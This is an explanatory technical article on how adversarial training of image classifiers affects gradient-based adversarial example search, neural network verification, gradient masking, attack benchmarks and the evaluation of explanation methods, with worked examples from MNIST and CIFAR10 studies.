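# How adversarial training affects adversarial example search and the evaluation of explanations

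## What are adversarial training, adversarial example search and explanation methods?

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input are less likely to change the network's output. Adversarial example search looks for small changes that do alter the output. Some searches follow the network's gradients towards an error, and others use a verifier, a program that can also prove that no such change exists. Explanation methods report which parts of an input the network's output depends on. Adversarial training affects how the output responds to small changes in the input, and most explanation methods rely on that response, as do many of the tests that researchers use to grade them.

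Most of the research uses image classifiers. Many studies use MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

### Classifiers, margins and budgets

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and computes a raw score for each class. These scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$, are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The logit margin is the difference between the largest logit and the second largest. For example, if a digit classifier gives "2" a logit of 7.2, "7" a logit of 5.9 and every other digit a lower logit, it predicts "2" with a logit margin of 1.3.

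The input margin is the size of the smallest change to x that alters the prediction, which is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. Computing the logit margin takes one pass through the network, but computing the input margin of a deep network exactly is intractable. Researchers usually use an upper bound instead, the distance to the closest misclassified point that some attack has found. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the logit margin with such an estimate on adversarially trained CIFAR models. The two margins ranked the test images similarly for most of the models, with correlations of up to 0.86, but not for two CIFAR10 models. A large logit margin is therefore only a hint that an input is hard to attack.

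A norm measures the size of a change δ. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The ε-ball around x contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε, and ε is called the perturbation budget. The same budget can allow much larger changes under the $\ell_\infty$ norm than under the $\ell_2$ norm. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets all 784 change by 0.1, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 lets one pixel change by 0.1 only if all the others stay the same.

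An adversarial example is an input inside the ε-ball around x that the network puts in a different class from x. If there is a proof that the ball contains none, x is ε-robust. The smallest budget at which x has an adversarial example is its critical ε, which is the input margin under another name. (Papers on training tend to count errors against the correct label, while papers on explanation compare with whatever the network predicted for x, right or wrong. The two conventions agree whenever the network classifies x correctly.)

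Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the large effect of tiny changes to networks' largely linear behavior. In a linear model, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixels, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the gap. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that shrinks the gap reduces it by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε = 0.1, m = 0.05 and n = 784, the gap shrinks by 3.9, three times the margin of 1.3 in the example above.

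### Searching with gradients

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the correct class is y. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

The argument from linearity leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every feature by the whole budget:

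$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a linear two-class model, this is the most damaging change that an $\ell_\infty$ budget permits, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at x, which may be quite different at a distance of ε. The guess is often good enough. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got an ordinarily trained network to misclassify 89.4% of the images perturbed this way.

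Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point $x^0$ inside the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball, which here means clipping any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
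5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the network misclassifies the final point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD with one step of size ε and no random start is the same as FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the edge of the ball from its centre.

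PGD's extra steps find adversarial examples that FGSM misses. On one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR10 networks, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, with the same budget each time. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the final loss values clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They granted that the ball could still contain an isolated point with much higher loss, which gradient steps would be unlikely to reach.

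### Training against the search

Adversarial training puts such a search inside the training loop. As an objective it is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce the loss under that change. In practice, a training step runs PGD on a batch of inputs, replaces the inputs with the perturbed versions and then updates θ as usual. Since PGD only approximates the inner maximum, the network trains against the changes that PGD finds, with no guarantee about its behaviour on the rest of the ball.

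Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network classified 95.2% of unperturbed images correctly after normal training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that part of this loss may be unavoidable. They illustrated this with a toy problem in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly related to it. A normally trained classifier averages the weak features and is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting all of them slightly. They proved that, for this problem, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the one strong feature instead, so it is right 95% of the time with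 or without an attack. Because the two classifiers depend on different features, accurate explanations of them should differ too.

The strength of adversarial training depends on the settings. Mądry's group trained their MNIST network on 40-step perturbations with a budget of 0.3, which is strong training. Adversarial training is modest when the budget is small, when the attack takes few steps (perhaps only one), or when only part of each batch is perturbed. There is no agreed cut-off, but training counts as modest if the network resists more changes than before and still has adversarial examples around many inputs.

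The budget affects how many steps training needs. Training on FGSM examples with a large budget can fail because the network overfits to the narrow set of changes that one step produces and gains no robustness to PGD. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM lands near the points PGD would find, and one step is a reasonable choice.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a mild form of adversarial training in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a very small MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units. After each pass through the data, they ran PGD on a random half of the training images and mixed the results with the untouched half. Accuracy fell from 93.76% to 92.85%, while the share of correctly classified test images proven ε-robust at a budget of 5% rose from 4% to 52.3%.

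Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD yields a lower bound because it may miss a worse point. The resulting networks are much easier to verify than adversarially trained ones, but they generally do worse on ordinary inputs, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

### What a verifier returns

When PGD finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. A verifier tries to settle the matter. For each class j other than the correct class y, it works on the problem

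$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \; f_y(x') - f_j(x')$$

and if the minimum is positive for every j, no point in the ball can overturn the prediction. A complete verifier solves the problem exactly, typically by splitting it into many smaller cases and discarding each case once a bound shows it to be safe. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier computes a cheaper lower bound on the minimum. The simplest method of this sort replaces each feature with the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ and pushes the intervals through the network layer by layer. A positive bound is a proof. A negative bound settles nothing, because the true minimum may still be positive.

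A verifier can therefore have three outcomes: it proves that no adversarial example exists, it finds a counterexample, which is an adversarial example, or it reaches no decision, usually because time ran out. Papers that use constraint solvers call these UNSAT, SAT and Unknown, because the solver tries to satisfy constraints that describe a counterexample.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring of the field's annual competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it, which is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Attacks and verifiers also overlap. NNV, one of the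 competing tools, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

### Three families of explanation

A saliency map gives every input feature a score for its influence on the output. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, which is the absolute value of the gradient of a class score at the input, $|\partial S_c / \partial x|$. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, and for an image the result is a heatmap. Such maps tend to be noisy. They can also miss features that matter, because a feature that has already had its full effect on the output has a gradient of zero. Another approach is to mask or alter features and record how the output changes, which is more direct but much slower.

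Counterfactual explanations show what would have had to differ for the network to decide otherwise. For instance, a refused loan applicant might see that the same application would have been approved with a higher income. The method searches for a nearby input for which the network makes a different prediction. If that input lies within the budget, it is by definition an adversarial example, and the two differ only in how people use them.

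A formal explanation is a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction won't change however the other features vary within the perturbation budget. The method establishes this guarantee by repeatedly calling a verifier. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a handwritten "2". The explanation includes some of the white pixels that form the digit, but also black background pixels, because turning those white could change the image into a "0" or a "3".

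### Why adversarial training matters for explanations

All of these methods depend on the network's sensitivity to small input changes, which adversarial training reduces. A saliency map shows the gradient, and FGSM and PGD use a closely related gradient to choose their steps. A counterfactual search within a fixed budget succeeds only if an adversarial example exists within that budget, so it fails more often on a network that has fewer of them. If an input is ε-robust, its formal explanation is the empty set, because no feature needs to stay fixed. After the half-perturbed training on MNIST described above, more than half of the correctly classified test images had empty explanations.

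Tests of explanation methods also depend on the network. Nielsen and colleagues hold that a good method's attributions should barely change when a small perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, and researchers can measure this by perturbing inputs and comparing the attribution maps. If adversarial training has smoothed the network around those inputs, the same saliency method may score better even though the method itself hasn't changed.

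## What does it show when a search finds no adversarial example?

If a search around an input finds no adversarial example, either the ε-ball contains none or the search missed one. The search's success rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. Adversarial training can lower the rate by removing adversarial examples or by making gradients less useful for finding the ones that remain. Anyone who interprets a lower success rate as greater robustness is assuming that the search missed few examples.

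### Counting successes

Papers calculate an attack's success rate by dividing the number of successes by different totals. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all test inputs. An input that the network already gets wrong needs no change, so it counts as a success at every budget. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, is then one minus the success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) divide by only the correctly classified inputs, so the network's ordinary errors don't count as successes for the attack.

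The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose, using invented counts, that network A had normal training, network B had modest adversarial training, and we run the same attack on 1,000 test images for each.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 800 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 570 | 440 |
| Success rate over correctly classified images | 60% | 55% |
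| Success rate over all images, ordinary errors included | 62% | 64% |
| Robust accuracy | 38% | 36% |

B looks more robust if one divides by the correctly classified images, and A looks more robust if one divides by all of them. The attack overturns a smaller share of B's correct predictions, but B had fewer correct predictions to lose. The figures are linked by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{ordinary accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate over correct inputs})$$

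which gives 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for A and 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 for B. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so a before-and-after comparison should report both factors. The convention common in work on explanations, which compares with the network's own prediction, avoids the problem, because every input is eligible and none counts as a success before the search begins.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts one chosen class. The success rate for a single target may therefore be far lower than the share of inputs that have adversarial examples. Running a targeted attack against many classes in turn and counting any success often finds more adversarial examples than an untargeted attack does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse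 Parameter-free Attacks*, compared the two approaches on networks from published defence papers. On CIFAR10 and two other sets of photographs, trying up to nine target classes gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 cases. For one CIFAR10 network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

When researchers run several attacks, they can report each attack's success rate or count an input as broken if any attack breaks it. The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommend the per-input count. It avoids concluding that model A is more robust against one attack and model B against another, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. It also includes adversarial examples that even the best single attack can miss. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR10 networks, four attacks run separately left robust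 accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, but the network classified only 29.35% of the images correctly under all four.

Each of these rates holds for only one budget, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots success against the budget as a curve. Other papers report the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this mixture of measures is one reason results from different papers are hard to compare.

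### Lower and upper bounds

A success settles the matter for its input, but a failure settles nothing. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that have adversarial examples, and an attack by itself supplies no upper bound below 100%. Upper bounds come from a verifier's proofs. If N is the number of tested inputs, A the number with a known adversarial example and P the number that a verifier has proved ε-robust, then

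$$\frac{A}{N} \;\le\; \text{share of inputs with an adversarial example} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{P}{N}$$

and the gap between the bounds is the share of undecided inputs.

For example, suppose PGD finds adversarial examples for 171 of 300 correctly classified inputs, a success rate of 57%. A verifier then proves 84 of the other 129 inputs ε-robust, finds counterexamples for 12 and runs out of time on 33. The lower bound on the share of inputs with adversarial examples rises to 183/300, or 61%. The upper bound is 216/300, or 72%, because the 33 unresolved inputs might also have them. With PGD alone, someone might have called 43% of the inputs robust, although the verifier proved only 28% robust.

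Sampling error comes on top if the 300 inputs stand in for a larger population. The usual 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ estimated from n randomly drawn inputs is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

With sampling error, the lower bound is 61% ± 5.5 points and the upper bound is 72% ± 5.1 points. The share of inputs with adversarial examples is therefore somewhere between 55%, the bottom of the lower interval, and 77%, the top of the upper one. Testing 1,200 inputs would halve the sampling error, but it wouldn't close the 11-point gap from the undecided inputs. Closing that gap would take more computing time or a better verifier.

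The size of that gap depends on the machine and the time limit as well as the network. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and the eight teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) compares both kinds of bound for networks with certified training. For an MNIST network with a budget of 0.4, an exact verifier had shown that robust accuracy was 52.40%. PGD with five random starts found no adversarial example for 54.96% of the images, so it missed existing ones for about 2.6%. A corrected version of PGD still missed about 1.7%. The gap between the bounds was smaller for the most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study. Proofs covered 93.32% of the test images,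 and the attacks failed on 93.96%, which left 0.64% undecided. Both networks had certified training, though, and an adversarially trained one would usually leave far more inputs undecided.

Even proofs that none of the tested inputs has an adversarial example cover only those inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call the usual experimental setup for assessing robustness misguided, though they value verifiers as a building block for formal explanations. One of their toy classifiers has a single input feature, predicts class 1 above a threshold of about 0.6946, and classifies all five training points correctly (0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). With ε = 0.005, none of the five has an adversarial example, since even the closest to the threshold, 0.7, can only move down to 0.695. Yet an input of 0.697 has one at 0.692. A smaller ε doesn't help, because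 some inputs always lie closer to the threshold than ε. The same is true of any classifier with more than one class and a continuous input space, so robustness around every possible input is impossible. This seems to me less damaging for a success rate on randomly drawn test inputs, which only estimates how common adversarial examples are around inputs of that kind.

### Why searches miss adversarial examples

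Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients misdirect an attack even though the ball contains adversarial examples. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the warning about masking to Athalye and colleagues, who showed that some defences only hid the gradients without removing the underlying weakness. A defence can mask gradients on purpose, but ordinary training can also mask them.

One cause is a loss of almost zero. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the input is

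$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x f_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. With a logit margin of 20, the second most likely class has a probability of about two in a billion. At larger margins, the computer's limited precision rounds the gradient to exactly zero. FGSM and PGD move each feature by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the search doesn't change the input.

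Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a published CIFAR10 defence with an ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. A strong attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while the four attacks together reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the network's predictions, but here it made PGD far more effective, so accuracy under an attack like this partly reflects the scale of the logits.

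Their remedy is a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{f_y - \max_{i \ne y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a digit classifier gives the correct class a logit of 7.2 and the next two classes 5.9 and 3.2, the DLR loss is −1.3/4.0 = −0.325. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss.

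Lee and Chandrakasan found the zero-loss problem in many conventionally trained networks. They corrected for it by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is large. This lowered one CIFAR10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%, and one TinyImageNet network's accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 3.36%. Training without any penalty on large weights made the problem worse, because large weights inflate the logits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from ballots, and traces them to the same limits of floating-point arithmetic.

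Networks also contain components whose slope changes abruptly. The ReLU activation keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. A perturbation can change which values get through, and the gradient computed at the original input then no longer matches the units active at the perturbed input. In one CIFAR10 network, an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 (8 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Replacing these components with smooth approximations when computing the gradient usually changed accuracy under PGD by one percentage point or less. Accuracy under FGSM, which takes the whole budget in one step, sometimes changed by more than ten points.

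An attack may also miss adversarial examples because it stops too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR10 network with no weight penalty and another with a penalty that grew during training. After five steps of PGD, accuracy was 0.12% without the penalty and 7.11% with it. After 100 steps, the penalised network's accuracy had also fallen below 0.1%, so the penalty had only slowed the search.

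More steps don't make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off at a suboptimal value with each. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. Across 43 defended networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with the fixed step size that most often did best, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size in that comparison.

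Finally, an attack can find an adversarial example and then discard it. Basic PGD checks only its final point, but its path may cross into another class and then back out. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the network. The remedy is to keep the best point on the path.

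Such errors affect some networks more than others, so they can distort comparisons. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed more robust by 10.14 percentage points under PGD. After the corrections for zero loss and abrupt slopes, the advantage was 0.41 points. In another experiment, the corrections cut a normally trained network's accuracy under FGSM from 21.90% to 5.94%, but an adversarially trained network's only from 67.62% to 66.46%. The uncorrected attack understated the benefit of adversarial training because it missed far more adversarial examples on the normally trained network. When a defence masks gradients, a weak attack overstates the defence's benefit.

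### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned these failures into six automatic checks on an attack's behaviour.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient of the loss at the input | The gradient is zero or the computation fails |
| Unstable predictions | The average relative change in the loss at 100 random points very close to the input | The change is at least 10% |
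| Silent success | Every point on the attack's path | The last point fails but an earlier one is adversarial |
| Incomplete optimisation | Progress in the best loss over the last 10 steps, as a share of all progress | The share is at least 1% |
| Transfer failure | The attack's result on a substitute network and on the real one | It fools only the substitute |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The result of an attack with no budget limit | Even this attack fails |

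Transfer failure matters when a defence includes a step that has no usable gradient, such as image compression. Researchers then often attack a version of the network without that step and hope that the adversarial examples they find also work on the full network. The unconstrained attack tests the search. With no limit on the change, the attack could turn the input into any other image, including one that the network puts in another class. A solution therefore certainly exists, and if the attack doesn't find one, the fault must lie in the search.

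Under the protocol, the researcher starts by checking the first two indicators on a small random sample (10 inputs in the paper's experiments), because bad gradients would make a full run pointless. Once the gradients are usable, the researcher runs the attack on all the inputs, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack with fixes where needed. If the attack still fails and none of these problems appears, the researcher finally runs the unconstrained attack.

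They tried this on seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. Six already had a reputation for flawed evaluations. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy in a replication of its original evaluation, under Auto-PGD with two losses, and after the fixes.

| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (saturated outputs) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
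| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its largest outputs) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the input | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a misleading output layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (an added "reject" class) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

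With 100 images, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, but every defence's accuracy fell by much more than that between the original evaluation and the one after the fixes. The flags also indicated the causes. Distillation gave zero gradients. The ensemble's original evaluation used only 10 steps of PGD, and 100 steps reduced the ensemble's accuracy to zero. In the evaluation of random transformations, the attack had found and discarded adversarial examples for 33% of the images. For k-winners-take-all, some flags remained after the fixes, so its true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

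The indicators flagged neither of two control networks under 100 steps of PGD. One had normal training and a robust accuracy of 0%, and the other had adversarial training and a robust accuracy of 48%. This is some evidence that the indicators don't flag a network simply because it resists attack.

The findings were less clear for six other networks with strong published results. Auto-PGD left them with robust accuracies between 47% and 90%, and the unconstrained attack failed on 2 to 10 of the 10 inputs checked for each network. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. I think they are right, but a failed unconstrained search shows only that the search can get stuck, not that an adversarial example exists within the budget. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much too high the reported accuracy is.

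The absence of flags also does not prove that a network is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can fix known faults without showing that a program has none.

### Attack ensembles and adaptive evaluation

Tuning an attack for every network takes skill, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

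- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, run against nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also run against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one network in the study, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack is particularly useful against masked gradients because it doesn't compute gradients.

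AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components, taken from recent defence papers. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one network where AutoAttack didn't give a lower figure, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used PGD with 180 restarts.

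AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it. For each of more than 120 defences, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which can come from another attack. The second figure is needed because AutoAttack also gives only a lower bound on the share of inputs with adversarial examples. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

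*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computing time by running AutoAttack without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, and reports accuracies about half a point above those on the leaderboard. A half-point difference in accuracy between two papers that cite AutoAttack may therefore come from the settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that an attack with a different objective, run with a standard optimiser and no restarts, gives about the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack. Agreement between separately designed attacks is mild evidence that neither misses many adversarial examples, although both rely on gradients and could share a weakness.

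An ensemble of attacks is useful for testing networks trained with fast forms of adversarial training, because these networks can learn to resist little besides the attack used in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack for this reason when comparing fast training methods on CIFAR10. The robust accuracy of one method, FreeAT, was 40.23% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255 and 0% at 16/255.

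A fixed ensemble can't adapt to a defence it wasn't built for. In an adaptive evaluation, researchers study how the defence works and change the attack's loss or gradient computation to suit. Pintor and colleagues found that, for the JPEG defence, Auto-PGD on a substitute network left a robust accuracy of at least 51%, while an attack that approximated the gradient of the compression step left 1%. For k-winners-take-all, they found that averaging the gradient over many random perturbations, together with the other fixes, lowered accuracy from 28% to 9%. Standard adversarial training adds no compression step or randomness, so researchers have fewer ways to adapt an attack to it. Such a network could still have flat regions where gradient searches stall.

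Varying the budget is another way to test for masking. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so the true share of inputs with adversarial examples can't fall as ε grows. If the measured success rate falls, the search has missed some adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes this kind of irregular result for Auto-PGD on one of its networks. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies a related test to defences that compress an image before classifying it, using 400 steps of PGD with a high budget. All the defences failed except Hyperprior, and the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Surviving a high-budget attack is stronger evidence of masking than breaking is evidence against it, because the same attack could still miss adversarial examples at a lower budget, where they are rarer.

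Automatic detection of gradient masking is still at an early stage. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its detector caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. Success on known cases is also weak evidence that the detector would catch kinds of masking that nobody has described yet.

### Benchmarks of attacks

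An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per input. Passes used for restarts or internal tuning count toward this limit, so attacks that rely on them can be compared fairly with simpler ones.

For every input, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation that each attack found. The smallest over all the attacks served as the reference, a sort of best possible attack. Each attack has a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. If ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the reference attack has broken every input, and S the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, the attack's optimality is

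$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

For example, with ρ = 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ = 10, a reference area of 3 and an attack area of 4.5, the score is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ gets 0%.

On CIFAR10 with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the two best attacks were versions of Auto-PGD, with average scores of 97.6% and 97.5%. The weakest FGSM implementations scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

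The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. With the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the features, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version used five random starts by default where the original used one, so it used up its passes on restarts before trying smaller budgets. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they weakened it because the number of passes was limited. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original code scored only 39.1% with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while another library's version scored 97%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, and the other version used the DLR loss.

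The benchmark also records how often each attack succeeds with no budget limit, and a rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. One implementation's rate was only 42.9% on CIFAR10 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. A paper that names only its attack leaves out the library, the loss and the number of passes, which can change the result more than the choice between two good attacks.

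The optimality score compares attacks with each other, and the benchmark covers only attacks that use gradients. If all 102 implementations miss an adversarial example, the reference attack misses it too, and the scores are the same as if the example didn't exist.

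## How far does modest adversarial training lower the success rate?

Modest adversarial training can cut a search's success rate by more than half or leave it almost unchanged, and both can happen on the same network at different budgets. Training raises the critical ε of most inputs, but the success rate at a given budget falls only if the critical ε of some inputs moves from below that budget to above it.

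### The distribution of critical ε

A perfect search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so at budget ε it succeeds on exactly the inputs whose critical ε is at most ε. The share of such inputs, F(ε), is both the perfect search's success rate and the cumulative distribution of critical ε. A real attack's success rate is at most F(ε) at every budget.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this curve for 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks that often serve as test cases for verifiers. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped those that each network misclassified, and ran a complete verifier at budgets from a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399. A proof at one budget covers all smaller budgets and a counterexample covers all larger ones, so a form of binary search needed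 about 12 verifier calls per image. If the verifier proved an image safe at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lay between the two, and they recorded 0.003. On test images, the average critical ε for each of the 12 networks ranged from 0.027 to 0.068.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of critical ε follows a bell curve. This is weak support, because a test on 100 images or fewer can easily miss a moderate departure from this distribution. For five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution on 400 other images. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples, but a larger sample also makes a real departure easier to detect. The log-normal distribution is probably best seen as a convenient approximation.

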